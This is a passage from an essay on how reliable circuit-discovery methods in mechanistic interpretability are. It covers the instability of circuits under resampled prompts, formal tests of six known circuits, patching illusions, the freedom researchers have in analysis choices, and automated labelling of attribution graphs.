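Researchers might also detect a wrong circuit by repeating the search and checking whether the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for EAP-IG, a popular version of edge attribution patching. The basic method estimates a connection's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between two prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which makes the estimate more accurate when the sensitivity varies.

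The researchers tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on identifying indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and choosing a year later than a given one. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

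The index averaged 0.56 when the prompts were resampled, which for two circuits of the same size means sharing about 72% of their connections. It averaged 0.79 with freshly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. Resampling may have changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did because a resampled set typically omits more than a third of the original prompts. The paraphrasing test also left out subject–verb agreement, so the averages don't cover the same tasks.

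Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). They disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so one could not choose between them by faithfulness score.

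Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of single connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used the basic gradient method instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average effect.

The results don't show that every circuit is this unstable. Many of the circuits in the study were poor. The resampled ones disagreed with the model on 44% of inputs on average, and a faithfulness test would probably have rejected a lot of them. The Jaccard index also gives trivial connections as much weight as vital ones, so circuits could share the same vital connections and still score as dissimilar. The study covers only one family of search methods, although the researchers expect others to have the same problem because they also average noisy scores and apply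 a cutoff.

### Six circuits under formal tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) put six known circuits through three strict tests. Two belong to transformers compiled from known programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that calculates how often a symbol occurs. The other four come from trained models: an induction circuit, the indirect-object circuit, the year-comparison circuit and a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions.

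In the equivalence test, the circuit has to outperform the full model on 40% to 60% of the prompts and do worse on the rest. In the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's scores are statistically related to the full model's. In the minimality test, they add random connections that shouldn't matter to the circuit and measure how much removing them changes the score. Removing each of the circuit's own connections has to change the score more than removing most of the random ones.

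| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year comparison | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The circuits known to be right pass every test, which is encouraging. But a pass means only that the test found no significant evidence of a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of each difference between the circuit's score and the model's. A circuit that scores very slightly higher than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

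The trained models' circuits did much better against random circuits. The indirect-object and year-comparison circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the year-comparison circuit, without making either less faithful.

In removal tests on the same two circuits, replacing activations throughout the model with those from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the activations in the circuit. The researchers did not see this when they replaced activations with zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

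### The right effect by the wrong route

Interventions can mislead even when they change the output as predicted. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied experiments that patch only part of an activation, such as a single direction thought to represent a feature. They found that such a patch can activate a normally dormant pathway, which makes the model behave as if the feature had changed.

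Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the right name is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later component uses it. The second is always 0 in normal use, although a negative value would push the model towards "John". The name is normally determined elsewhere in the model. A researcher searching for a direction that controls the name might find the diagonal, which weights the two numbers equally. Patching along the diagonal from a "John" run, (−1, 0), into a "Mary" run, (1, 0), gives (0, −1). The negative second number makes the model output "John", so the diagonal appears to store the name. Copying both numbers would instead give (−1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, showing that the model doesn't normally use this activation to determine the name.

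Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They show that the definition covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so researchers looking for illusions could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

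According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that an explanation of this kind can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model. That is a fair defence if the goal is control, since patching the diagonal in the example does change the name. But the patch doesn't show how the model normally chooses a name. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching either, and they discuss what further evidence would show that a patched direction is the right one.

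### From a model to a diagram

Before publishing a circuit diagram, researchers choose the prompts, the measure of success, the ablation method and the threshold for keeping a component, and then decide how to group and name the remaining components. The table shows how these options could multiply for the indirect-object task. The variance study compared the scoring methods, ways of combining scores and replacement values in the table, and the other options are illustrative.

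| Choice | Options | Possible diagrams so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Repeated name first, second or mixed | 3 |
| Measure | Logit difference or KL divergence | 6 |
| Scoring method | Four gradient-based methods | 24 |
| Combining scores across prompts | Sum or median | 48 |
| Replacement value | Another prompt's activation, an average, or an average for each position | 144 |
| Threshold | Keep 1%, 5% or 10% of connections | 432 |
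| Names | Two plausible descriptions for each of seven groups | 55,296 |

This assumes that everyone would sort the heads into the same seven groups. Some combinations may also lead to the same circuit, and some choices are easier to justify than others. But if a wrong hypothesis had a 1% chance of passing under each of the 432 combinations that precede naming, we would expect it to pass under about four. Few researchers would try them all, but readers can't judge the risk unless a paper reports how many were tried.

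### Safeguards and the evidence for them

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends registering analyses in advance as a safeguard, but doesn't test whether this improves circuit research. Psychologists began registering their analyses when many of their findings failed to replicate. Redwood had earlier tried something similar informally, asking Anthropic researchers to guess the causal-scrubbing scores for induction heads.

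Held-out prompts and random controls have better evidence behind them. Zhang and colleagues used both to show that the heads they added to the indirect-object circuit did more than fit the prompts used to select them. In the rhyme study, tests with random features showed that the position where steering worked provided little evidence about planning.

Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating every circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. A stable circuit can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time. In the example where A and B both copy the input, a search that always breaks ties in favour of A would be stable and still miss B.

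Automated labelling could limit researchers' freedom to choose flattering groups and names. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe the features in graphs of Gemma-2 2B and sort them into named groups. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had labelled. To score a group, they gave a language model the group's description and asked it which one of ten features belonged to the group.

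| Grouping | Correct feature chosen |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, using the 100 most influential features | 83.1% |
| Human | 66.6% |
| Random | 22.1% |
| Guessing | 10% |

In a similar test with text samples, GPT-5 mini's groups and the human ones both scored about 82%, and random groups scored 54.7%.

These scores show that the descriptions fit the groups, but not that the groups correspond to steps in the model's computation. Patel and colleagues came closer to testing that with 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Setting that group's features to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. But GPT-5 mini also sees the prompt, so it can work out that "Texas" is the missing step and look for features to match. Testing prompts that the model answers without an intermediate step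 would show whether GPT-5 mini invents one. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about.

### Exploring first, testing later

Some researchers would say that these standards are too strict for early work. Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. They had GPT-5 mini label graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, used another language model to narrow these down to ten, and found two they considered interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". These graphs can help researchers decide where to look, but two out of 1,000 can't show that Gemma often plans ahead. Patel and colleagues cite the poetry study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the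 more detailed work that followed it, as a precedent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

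This is a reasonable defence of qualitative findings, provided that researchers present them as hypotheses and then test them with interventions that could prove them wrong. Rival explanations must also predict different results for those interventions. In the XOR network, two different algorithms correctly predicted the result of every swap, so more swaps of the same kind could not have distinguished between them.
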